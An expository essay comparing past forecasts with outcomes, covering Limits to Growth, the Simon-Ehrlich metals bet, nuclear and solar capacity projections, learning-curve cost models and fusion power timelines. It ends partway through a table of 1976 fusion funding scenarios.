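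The resource loop causes the best-known collapse. Industry uses up the richest ores first, so each further tonne takes more capital to extract, leaving less to invest elsewhere. Once investment is too low to replace machines as they wear out, industry shrinks, farms get less fertiliser and fewer tractors, and food production falls. Population keeps growing for a while because birth rates respond slowly, and then it falls too.

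Delays make the overshoot worse. In a related simulation, the team assumed that the world would phase out the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The simulated amount in fish still rose for more than ten years and didn't return to its 1970 level until 1995. If a society waits for visible damage before acting, the damage will therefore keep growing after it acts.

Meadows and colleagues concluded that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that a sudden decline would most probably follow. They compared this with predicting that a ball thrown upwards will come down, but not how high it will go. That modesty was reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to score before 2072.

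### How long would copper last?

The book's most quoted pages don't come from World3 at all. They list 19 resources with simple estimates of how long each would last. The static index, s, is known reserves divided by current yearly use. The exponential index allows for growing use. If use starts at C a year and grows at a rate r, total use after T years is C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. Setting that equal to the reserves, which are s × C, gives

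T = ln(rs + 1)/r

The Limits to Growth listed copper reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at constant use. With use growing by 4.6% a year, they would last only 21 years from 1970, until 1991 (ln(0.046 × 36 + 1) / 0.046 ≈ 21). Five times the reserves would last 48 years, until 2018. Forecasts that AI developers will run out of human-written text use the same kind of calculation.

Copper did not run out by either date. The later date assumed a supply of five times the 1970 reserves, which was, if anything, too low. The world has mined about 700 million tonnes of copper since 1970, and the US Geological Survey still counts about a billion tonnes of reserves, for a total of more than five times the 1970 figure. The later date was wrong because demand grew only a little over 2% a year. At 2.3%, half the assumed rate, five times the 1970 reserves would last 71 years instead of 48.

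Critics often present these figures as failed predictions, which is partly unfair. Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitution. They ran a separate model for chromium that included these factors. In that model, chromium lasted 125 years, compared with 420 under the static index and 95 under the exponential one, and its price rose long before it ran out. World3's main scenario, the "standard run", assumed enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use, far more than the copper figure.

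The criticism is still partly deserved. *The Limits to Growth* said that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth", and called the exponential index a probable lifetime. It also argued that if demand kept growing exponentially, most important resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, however optimistic one was about discovery, technology, substitution and recycling. But substitution and recycling are two of the main ways in which demand for newly mined metal stops growing exponentially, so assuming continued exponential growth rules out much of what the optimists expected.

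### The Sussex critique and later comparisons with data

In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex argued in *Models of Doom* that World3 collapsed because its builders had allowed technology to improve only in limited steps while demand grew without end. The Sussex team found that letting resource supplies and pollution control improve by a percent or two every year postponed the collapse indefinitely. Meadows and colleagues replied, fairly, that no technology is free or automatic. The two sides disagreed about whether improvement could continue for as long as growth did, and the model couldn't settle that because each side had to put its answer in as an assumption.

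Graham Turner later compared the scenarios with what had happened and found that the data most closely matched one that ended in collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in *Update to limits to growth* with newer data and four scenarios. The two that fitted best were one that ended in collapse and one in which rapid technological progress led to a much gentler decline.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. The new version still showed overshoot and collapse within about a decade, though most peaks were higher and came a few years later.

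These matches are weak evidence of a coming collapse. The scenarios diverge only once resource scarcity or pollution begins to constrain growth. A good match before then supports the model's growth rates but barely tests its assumed limits, just as early oil production data couldn't establish the total recoverable oil in Hubbert's forecast. Refitting the parameters doesn't fix this, because the model still contains the finite resource and the feedback loops that cause the collapse.

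We can now begin to test the model. According to *Limits to Growth was right about collapse*, industrial output in the standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* points out that vehicle production figures don't show the severe slump that the recalibrated curve implied by 2025. Vehicles are only one industry, and a delay of a few years wouldn't refute the model. But if each update moves the peak later, the model's supporters should say in advance how late a peak would lead them to abandon the model.

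### The bet of 1980

Simon thought that shortages made people inventive and that resources would become cheaper in the long run. He challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would. Simon took the greater risk, since prices can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by any amount.

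World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The table lists the lifetimes from *The Limits to Growth* alongside the price changes from Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), which uses yearly average prices.

| Metal | Years of reserves at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves | Real price, 1980 to 1990 |
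|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 | Slightly lower |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | About 20% lower |
| Nickel | 150 | 53 | 96 | Slightly lower |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | Over 60% lower |
| Tungsten | 40 | 28 | 72 | Over 60% lower |

Tin had the shortest expected life of the five metals, and its price was one of the two that fell furthest, from $8.72 a pound to $3.88 even before adjusting for inflation.

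In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Accounts differ on how far the price of the metals had fallen. Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* gives more than 50%, while Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* gives 36%. The smaller figure fits the cheque if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices had risen by about 58% since 1980, so a $1,000 basket whose price kept up with inflation would have cost about $1,580, and 36% of that is roughly $570. On this reading, the metals cost about $1,000 in both 1980 and 1990, and Ehrlich lost because consumer prices overall had risen.

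### Was Simon lucky?

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade Ehrlich and Simon actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Sabin notes that it began after ten years of mostly rising metal prices, so prices had plenty of room to fall.

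Other researchers have got different results by changing the question:

| Study | What it compared | How often Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket price after inflation, 99 periods | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by calendar decade | About half |
| Human Progress | Basket price in hours of work, 110 periods | 54.2% |
| Human Progress | The same, leaving out wars | 69.9% |

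In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) treated the bet as a financial contract. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports that Simon won 37% of the time in their simulation.

Kiel and colleagues' percentage is less precise than it looks. Their periods overlap, so a single price boom affects many of them, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. Six wins out of ten could easily happen by chance if each side were equally likely to win.

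The form of the bet also favoured Ehrlich. Suppose he holds $200 each of two metals, and over a decade one doubles in price while the other halves. His $400 is now worth $500, a gain of 25%. If both prices return to their old levels over the next decade, a new bet with $200 on each metal gains another 25%. Ehrlich would win twice even though neither metal had become more expensive over the twenty years. This may partly explain why he does better with a basket than when each metal counts separately.

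A single result could distinguish the two theories only if it was much more likely under one than the other. Recessions, wars, cartels and speculation can move metal prices by tens of percent in a decade, while a scarcity trend of 1% a year adds only about 10%. If a lower price in 1990 had a 60% chance under Simon's theory and a 35% chance under Ehrlich's, someone who had trusted both equally should have favoured Simon by only 12 to 7 after seeing the price fall. The fact that all five metals fell in price adds little evidence, because the same economic conditions affected them all.

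Both pessimists and optimists about resources have lost bets on prices. In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons bet that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, but it averaged $80. After his bet with Ehrlich, Simon bet that timber would become cheaper, and he lost.

Longer records support Simon better. A rise of 1% a year would more than triple a price in 120 years, yet Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much after inflation as they did in 1900. Meanwhile, yearly copper production has grown 40-fold and nickel production 250-fold. Lawn (2010) objects in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show only which resources are scarce relative to others, so they could miss a scarcity that affects everything. Measuring prices in hours of work, as Human Progress does, partly addresses this objection. An hour of American blue-collar work bought almost eight times as much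 of the basket in 2019 as in 1900, which would be surprising if materials in general were running short. But this measure also reflects higher productivity, so it shows what workers can afford more directly than what remains in the ground.

### What high prices can and can't fix

Simon expected people to respond to high prices by using less, looking for new supplies, finding substitutes and recycling. People did several of these things after the price of tin rose sharply in the late 1970s. Prospectors found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and by the end of the 1980s Brazil produced about a quarter of the world's tin. Packaging companies switched to aluminium and plastic. An international cartel tried to hold the price up by storing tin, but it ran out of money in 1985, and the price fell by more than half within six months.

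None of this happens at once. A new mine can take more than ten years to open, so a shortage may last long enough to do serious harm even if the price eventually falls. Food is the worst case, because poor people respond to high prices by eating less. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after, but many labourers couldn't afford it.

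Prices also do nothing about harms that nobody pays for. A factory that has to buy copper has a reason to use less of it, but may have no reason to stop polluting a river. Sabin points out that the cleaner air Simon liked to cite came partly from laws that environmentalists fought for, including limits on lead in petrol and paint. Governments protected the ozone layer through a treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, after scientists warned that it was being damaged.

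Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, saying that he would bet on human welfare itself, not on indirect measures of it. He would have lost on 11 of the 15. The planet did warm, but some of the other trends were poor measures of harm. For example, farmland per person can shrink simply because yields rise.

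In 1972, Meadows and colleagues also worried about carbon dioxide. They estimated that fossil fuels emitted about 20 billion tons of it a year, a figure that has since nearly doubled. They hoped nuclear power would replace fossil fuels before the gas had any measurable effect on the climate.

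## Power plant forecasts: nuclear too high, solar too low

Many governments in the 1970s hoped that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels. Official forecasts put the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 at seven to fifteen times what utilities built. Thirty years later, energy forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power, repeatedly expecting its growth to level off when it kept accelerating.

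Both technologies already worked when these forecasts came out, so forecasters misjudged how fast they would spread, not when they would be invented. Costs explain much of why the nuclear forecasts were too high and the solar forecasts too low. Reactors generally became more expensive as companies built more of them, while solar panels became cheaper.

### Nuclear forecasts for 2000

A power plant's capacity is the most electricity it can produce at one moment. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. In 1955 the world had two small power reactors with a combined capacity of 0.007 GW, and the industry expected to have about 200 reactors with 92 GW by the end of 1975.

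*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) gives two official forecasts, one from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and one from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for civilian nuclear technology. All figures below are worldwide and in gigawatts.

| End of year | AEC range | IAEA, most likely | IAEA, maximum | Actual |
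|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 198–269 | 255 | 287 | About 135 |
| 1985 | 521–695 | 663 | 850 | About 250 |
| 1990 | 1,050–1,475 | 1,350 | 1,850 | About 320 |
| 2000 | 2,450–3,950 | 3,600 | 5,300 | 351 |

The IAEA's most likely forecast was about twice the actual nuclear capacity after five years, four times after fifteen and ten times after twenty-five. The forecasters did expect growth to slow, from about 36% a year between 1970 and 1975 to an average of 16% a year until 2000, but actual growth was between 5% and 6%. The AEC's range for 2000 was far too high, and also far too narrow, since its highest figure was only 1.6 times its lowest.

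The IAEA's forecast for 2000 is often given as an even larger number, 4,450 GW, for example in *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report*. That number is the midpoint between the most likely and maximum figures. Goodman and Krymm used the maximum as a hypothetical case to test whether the world could supply enough uranium, so it is fairer to judge the forecast by the most likely figure, 3,600 GW.

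The AEC expected 850 to 1,400 GW for the United States alone. The country had 98 GW in 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Academy also reports that the government had once expected almost 700 GW of growth in the 1990s. Instead, the number of American reactors fell from 111 to 103 during that decade, by the EIA's count.

Newer forecasts weren't always more accurate. In 1962, American forecasters expected the country to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. They raised this to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971, during a wave of reactor orders, then cut it to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the oldest forecast was the closest, and the 1974 forecast, made only six years ahead, was too high by a factor of two.

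The forecasts for 2000 then came down in steps. In 1975 the AEC's successor cut the low forecast for the United States from 850 to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By 1980 an IAEA estimate for the world had fallen to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, which was still at least three times too high. A chart in an IAEA (1989) article shows the agency's low estimates falling repeatedly through the 1980s. Each time, forecasters corrected only enough to account for the latest shortfall.

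In 1992 the Status Report, written by critics of the nuclear industry, gave an upper limit of 360 GW for 2000. That was almost exactly right, but it was an easier forecast because reactors take so long to build that nearly every plant that could open by 2000 was already under construction.

### Why the nuclear forecasts were too high

*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) describes how forecasters usually projected the number of nuclear reactors. They estimated how much electricity the country would use, worked out how many power plants that would require, subtracted existing plants and gave nuclear power a share of the rest. Any error in the demand forecast carried through to the number of reactors.

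Before the 1973 oil crisis, most forecasters expected electricity use in industrial countries to keep growing by 7% to 8% a year until 2000. At 7.5%, use would have risen about sixfold between 1975 and 2000, but in the United States it roughly doubled. In France, an official commission forecast in 1973 that demand would reach 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but actual demand was 430 (Grubler 2009, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*).

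Slower growth in demand hurts new power plants more than old ones. A country needs almost twice as many plants after ten years if demand grows by 7% a year, but only 22% more if it grows by 2%. Ignoring replacements for old plants, that slowdown shrinks the market for new ones by more than three quarters. The newest technology loses the most because all its sales come from that market.

Goodman and Krymm expected 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, about 40% of all generating capacity, which implies a total of 9,000 GW. The world actually had roughly 3,400 GW of power plants of every kind, less than they had forecast for nuclear plants alone. Their implied total was therefore too high by a factor of about 2.6, which gives a rough estimate of their error on demand. They also overestimated nuclear power's share of capacity by a factor of nearly four, since reactors made up only about 10%.

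Forecasters of total energy use also did badly. Lane reviewed 21 American energy studies, and those that assumed historical growth would continue averaged 192 quads for 2000 (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units). Lane thought 120 to 150 more likely. The country used about 99. One scenario in the review, the Ford Foundation's "zero energy growth", put the figure at 100, but Lane left it out of the average for the conservation-minded forecasts. The American Academy mentions that the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who wanted to show that the country could run on renewable energy, also came close. Neither the Ford scenario nor Lovins's estimate was an attempt to predict the most likely future.

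High oil prices should have helped nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, so a reactor's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. On cost alone, almost every new plant meant to run around the clock should have been nuclear from 1980 onwards. But the oil crisis also slowed economic growth, encouraged people to save energy and raised interest rates.

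Interest matters more for reactors than for most power plants because so much of the cost comes before the plant sells any electricity. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion in equal yearly amounts over five years and borrows at 5%. It owes about $1.1 billion when the plant opens. If construction takes nine years and the rate is 10%, it owes about $1.5 billion for the same work. American utilities planned on five years of construction for plants begun in 1967 and nine for those begun in 1974, and the work itself had also become much more expensive.

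Goodman and Krymm listed finance, licensing, public attitudes and accident risks as limits on growth, and wrote that several of them couldn't yet be quantified. Yet their most likely forecast was only a third lower than their maximum case, which left out the constraints specific to nuclear power and based its growth on cost alone. The actual result was 93% lower than that maximum. They identified the main obstacles but gave them far too little weight in their forecast.

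Stricter safety rules also raised the cost of American reactors, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the accident can't explain the collapse in orders, because in 1975 and 1976 utilities had already cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered.

The forecasters' jobs may explain some of their optimism. Congress had created the AEC to promote atomic energy as well as control it, and under its founding statute the IAEA is meant to expand atomic energy's contribution to prosperity. A forecast of rapid growth could help justify research budgets and uranium plants. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite evidence that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Honest forecasters who learned from their mistakes should have corrected that sooner. The demand forecasts are weaker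 evidence that forecasters were promoting nuclear power, because organisations with no reactors to sell also forecast high demand. For example, the National Petroleum Council, an oil industry body, expected Americans to use 200 quads of energy in 2000.

### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known nuclear forecast is older than these. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter" in their homes.

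Strauss was talking about the price of household electricity a generation later, but he gave no year, price or number of reactors. He also didn't say that electricity would be free, because a utility can charge a fixed monthly fee for power it doesn't meter. The forecast failed on any reasonable reading. Utilities still meter electricity, and according to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of electricity from American reactors generally rose two- or threefold over the following decades.

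But we can learn little from Strauss's remark about the forecasts of the 1970s. Goodman and Krymm's case required nuclear electricity only to be cheaper than electricity from oil at more than $10 a barrel, not too cheap to meter.

### Do reactors become more expensive with experience?

France is the strongest evidence against blaming rising costs on American lawsuits and changing rules. One state-owned utility ordered standard reactors in large batches, regulation was stable, and protests had little effect. Between the early 1970s and 2000, the utility built 58 reactors of the same basic kind, which eventually supplied almost 80% of the country's electricity.

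Grubler found that costs rose anyway, a result he calls "negative learning". After inflation, the last generation of French reactors cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as the first. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four. The utility had moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300 and then 1,500 megawatts because it expected larger units to be cheaper, but they were harder to build. French engineers also redesigned the reactor so they would no longer need an American licence.

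Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, repeated the analysis with construction costs that the French national auditor published in 2012. They found a smaller cost increase than earlier studies had, and found that costs fell as the utility built more reactors of the same size and type. Costs could rise overall but fall within a design if builders learn from repeating the design and lose much of what they learned when they change it.

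*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose quickly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused Lovering's team of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in a single night.

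Overnight cost is a reasonable measure of whether the work itself became more expensive, but a poor guide to what utilities paid or how many reactors they would order. It excludes interest, and a delay can add a great deal of interest even if the amount of work stays the same. Lovering's team is more convincing on whether rising costs are inevitable, since a few real declines are enough to show that they aren't. But the 1975 forecasts depended on costs staying low across most of the world, and that didn't happen even in France.

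### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of how the cost of aeroplanes falls as a factory makes more of them. The regularity that now has his name, Wright's law, is that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. As an equation,

C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units produced so far, C is the cost of the next one, C₁ is the cost of the first and b sets how quickly cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever Q was before, so the learning rate is

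L = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Suppose solar panels cost $1 per watt when the world has made 1 GW of them. At this learning rate, they will cost 80 cents per watt after 2 GW, 64 cents after 4 GW and about 11 cents after 1,000 GW, which is almost ten doublings. At a learning rate of 25%, they would cost about 6 cents after 1,000 GW. A small error in the learning rate becomes a large error in cost after many doublings.

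The learning rate can also be negative. French nuclear capacity doubled about 3.6 times after the first six reactors. If cost tripled over that period, as Grubler's figures imply, it rose by about 35% with each doubling.

Wright's law gives a conditional forecast of cost, one that depends on a separate prediction of future production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law on 51 products and technologies, using the actual production figures for the years being forecast. Even with those figures, the law did only about as well as assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, which the paper calls Moore's law after the trend in computer chips.

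If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, Wright's law makes cost fall exponentially at the rate b × r, so the two laws give the same forecast. If production grows by 30% a year and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by about 8% a year. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

It also means that a steady record can't show whether production causes the savings. Lower prices may lead people to buy more, or research may reduce costs regardless of how much factories produce. The cause matters a great deal to a government that plans to triple production and expects the price to fall faster as a result, though not to someone who only wants to extend present trends.

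### Solar outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the nuclear agency, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In 2025, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They wrote in pv magazine that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but its projections of solar power were far too low.

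Even the IEA's most ambitious solar projection in those thirty years now looks cautious. In the 2022 outlook's scenario for reaching global net-zero emissions by 2050, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 and then decline. The world added 593 GW in 2024, which is 90% of the peak projected for sixteen years later.

Lopez and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they advocate a fully renewable energy system. In their own work, solar capacity reaches 63.4 terawatts (63,400 GW) in 2050, about four times the IEA's highest figure. It is too early to test that figure, although anyone can check their criticism of the old outlooks.

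Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks from the IEA's main scenario in the 2010s with actual annual solar installations. Each outlook started from the latest yearly figure and projected that installations would stay near that level for decades. The next year's figure was higher, so the IEA raised its starting point and drew another nearly flat line.

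A forecast that holds yearly solar installations constant still predicts growth, because total capacity rises by the same amount every year. But it quickly falls behind an exponential trend. If installations actually grow by 30% a year, the forecast for the tenth year is too low by a factor of almost 14, and the forecast for the total built over the ten years is too low by a factor of 5.5. Forecasters who restart the flat line each year from the latest figure correct only its first point.

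The projections also conflicted with Wright's law. At the end of 2018, the world had about 500 GW of solar capacity and was adding roughly 100 GW a year. Twenty more years at that rate would multiply the total by five, which is 2.3 doublings. With the learning rate of 20% to 25% that Koomey gives for solar panels, their cost would fall by 40% to 49%. Buyers would probably want more panels each year if the cost fell that much.

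Koomey suspects that the IEA treated government policy as the main force behind solar growth, so that growth stopped in its model when governments stopped strengthening their policies. The model may also have contained fixed limits on how much wind and solar power a grid could take. In 1999, Koomey and his colleagues found three layers of such limits in the US government's energy model, which kept wind power from growing even under a high carbon tax.

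The IEA sharply raised its wind and solar forecasts in 2020 and 2021. Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*, reports that the IEA changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects in its 2020 outlook, which greatly increased their projected growth. In May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast of that year's wind and solar growth by more than 25% from six months earlier, because the Covid-19 pandemic had done less damage than it expected and more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies.

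### Are the outlooks forecasts?

The IEA tells its critics that its outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. Each scenario shows what would follow from a stated set of policies, and governments often adopt stronger policies. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* likewise calls the main scenarios exploratory.

This defence is fair against someone who compares a scenario with no new policies to a world with many. It doesn't explain why the policies already in force should have produced rapid growth until the year of publication and almost none afterwards. It also doesn't cover the agency's short-term market reports, which are forecasts and were also too low in 2020. And when Chinese developers build without subsidies, a scenario based on subsidies omits some cause of growth besides policy.

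Readers also used the scenarios as forecasts, whatever the IEA called them. Investors and governments need forecasts, and if the best-known agency in the field offers only scenarios, many will treat the central one as its prediction. The IEA could have prevented much of this confusion by attaching probabilities to its scenarios.

In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth from 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. Solar accounted for more than 70% of the cut. The IEA expected the United States to install 140 GW less solar capacity than it had forecast a year earlier, because of expiring tax credits, restrictions on foreign suppliers and a halt to permits on federal land. It also cut its forecast for China, where policy was changing too, by 129 GW. Higher forecasts for India, the Middle East and other markets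 partly offset these cuts.

Policy clearly matters, then, and critics who expect every IEA forecast to be too low could be wrong this time. But like earlier forecasts, the new one keeps yearly solar additions nearly flat, at around 600 GW until 2029, before they approach 700 GW in 2030.

### How wrong can a cost trend be?

Farmer and Lafond worked out how much error to expect from a cost trend. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. K is the standard deviation of those shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and h is the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error in log cost is then roughly

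K²(h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so h years add hK². The second term comes from not knowing the trend exactly. The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies the error by h and the variance by h². The two terms are equal when h equals m, so if a forecaster looks further ahead than the data go back, uncertainty about the trend adds more variance than future shocks do. METR's data on AI time horizons go back about seven years, so by this rule a forecast beyond about 2033 would depend mostly on whether the measured trend was right.

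For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in cost up to 2013. Log cost fell by an average of 0.10 a year, and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58, and so a standard deviation of 0.76. The middle forecast is a fall from 82 cents per watt to about 15 cents, with a 95% range of about 3 to 67 cents.

That range is too narrow, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond found this by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies as if from various past dates, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. After adjusting for this, they estimated a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared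 with about 1% under the simple formula.

Even the adjusted version probably understates the risk. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known that nuclear power would be one of them. The test measures how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, which is an easier question than the one forecasters usually face.

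### Expert judgment against cost models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. It does the same for forecasts made with Wright's law and Moore's law, using only the data available at the time.

The models' middle forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included those costs more often. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' ranges had missed more often in the past.

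Farmer and Lafond found a slight error in the other direction, with progress at long horizons a little slower than the trend. Their data were mostly on chemicals, many from records that ended in 1972, while Meng's team studied energy technologies in a period when several became much cheaper. Neither result supports a general rule that technology forecasts are too cautious or too bold. Forecasts from today's energy models still seem to be too cautious more often than too bold, at least for fast-moving technologies. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic.

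The models in Meng's comparison projected lower future costs for more modular technologies, which are made of many small, similar units. Solar panels and reactors fit this pattern. A factory makes millions of nearly identical panels and can try an improvement within months. In 2000 the world had 438 power reactors, of many designs, and a builder might wait ten years to learn whether a change had saved money.

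Forecasts also depend on which units count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* finds that forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen from water can differ widely even when they use the same learning rate, partly because modellers disagree about how much a company learns from other designs or other countries. When French builders moved to larger reactors, their earlier experience helped less than they had expected.

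Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about the technology instead of its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers convert these ratings into a range of learning rates based on past technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. However, the test covered only three technologies, and their costs were already known.

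## Fusion power: dates that depended on money and unsolved physics

Researchers and governments have been giving dates for the first fusion power plant since the 1950s, but none exists yet. Researchers usually defend the missed dates by saying that governments never paid for the work the dates assumed. That is largely true of the dates for a power plant, but forecasters also missed their dates for simpler milestones in years when money was plentiful.

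### What a fusion plant has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At about 100 million degrees Celsius, the mixture is a plasma, a gas of loose electrons and nuclei, and the nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. The plasma must be hot and dense enough and hold its heat long enough, at the same time. According to GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, researchers reached a sufficient density in 1953 and a sufficient temperature in 1962, but each time without meeting the other conditions.

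The two main approaches to fusion are magnetic and inertial confinement. The leading magnetic design, the tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a hollow ring. In inertial fusion, lasers or other beams crush a tiny fuel pellet so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

Researchers measure success by Q, the fusion energy produced divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. They call a Q of 1 breakeven, but a power plant needs much more. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and half the electricity its heaters use reaches the plasma as heat. For each unit of heat put into the plasma, the plant uses two units of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) units, so it has no electricity to sell until Q passes 4. It must also run reliably for years while neutrons damage its walls, make its own tritium, and compete with other power plants on price.

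### Seventy years of dates

In the 1950s, researchers thought the right conditions for fusion would be fairly simple to achieve. By February 1968, the physicist David Rose was more cautious, saying that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid (Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). Most of the later dates below come from American officials.

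| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | American researchers | Demonstration reactor | Within 10 years |
| 1968 | David Rose | Fusion power on the grid | In 25 to 35 years |
| 1973 | Atomic Energy Commission | Magnetic breakeven | Late 1970s |
| 1975 | Atomic Energy Commission | Laser breakeven | 1978 |
| 1976 | Federal fusion plan | Demonstration plant | 1990 to 2005, depending on funding |
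| 1979 | Department of Energy | Magnetic breakeven | Mid-1980s |
| 1980 | Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 |
| 1990 | Federal advisory panel | Demonstration plant | 2025 |

None of the demonstration plants exists. Laser researchers reached breakeven in 2022, 44 years after the date forecast in 1975, and magnetic machines hadn't reached it by then.

In an old joke, fusion power is always 30 years away. Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, writes in *Fusion power's future* that the promised wait for a reactor has always been about as long as the research had already lasted. The table fits this only loosely, since in 1980 the American programme was almost 30 years old and Congress's target was 20 years away. But the rule has some logic, because someone who knows only that a search has gone on for 30 years without success has some reason to expect it to take about 30 more.

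### The 1976 plan and its five budgets

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran federal energy research in the mid-1970s, made the most careful of these forecasts. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five funding levels and gives a demonstration date for all but the lowest. The costs below are in 1978 dollars.

| Level of funding | How the work would proceed | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 to opening |
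|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Basic understanding, no fixed goal | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Moderate | New projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
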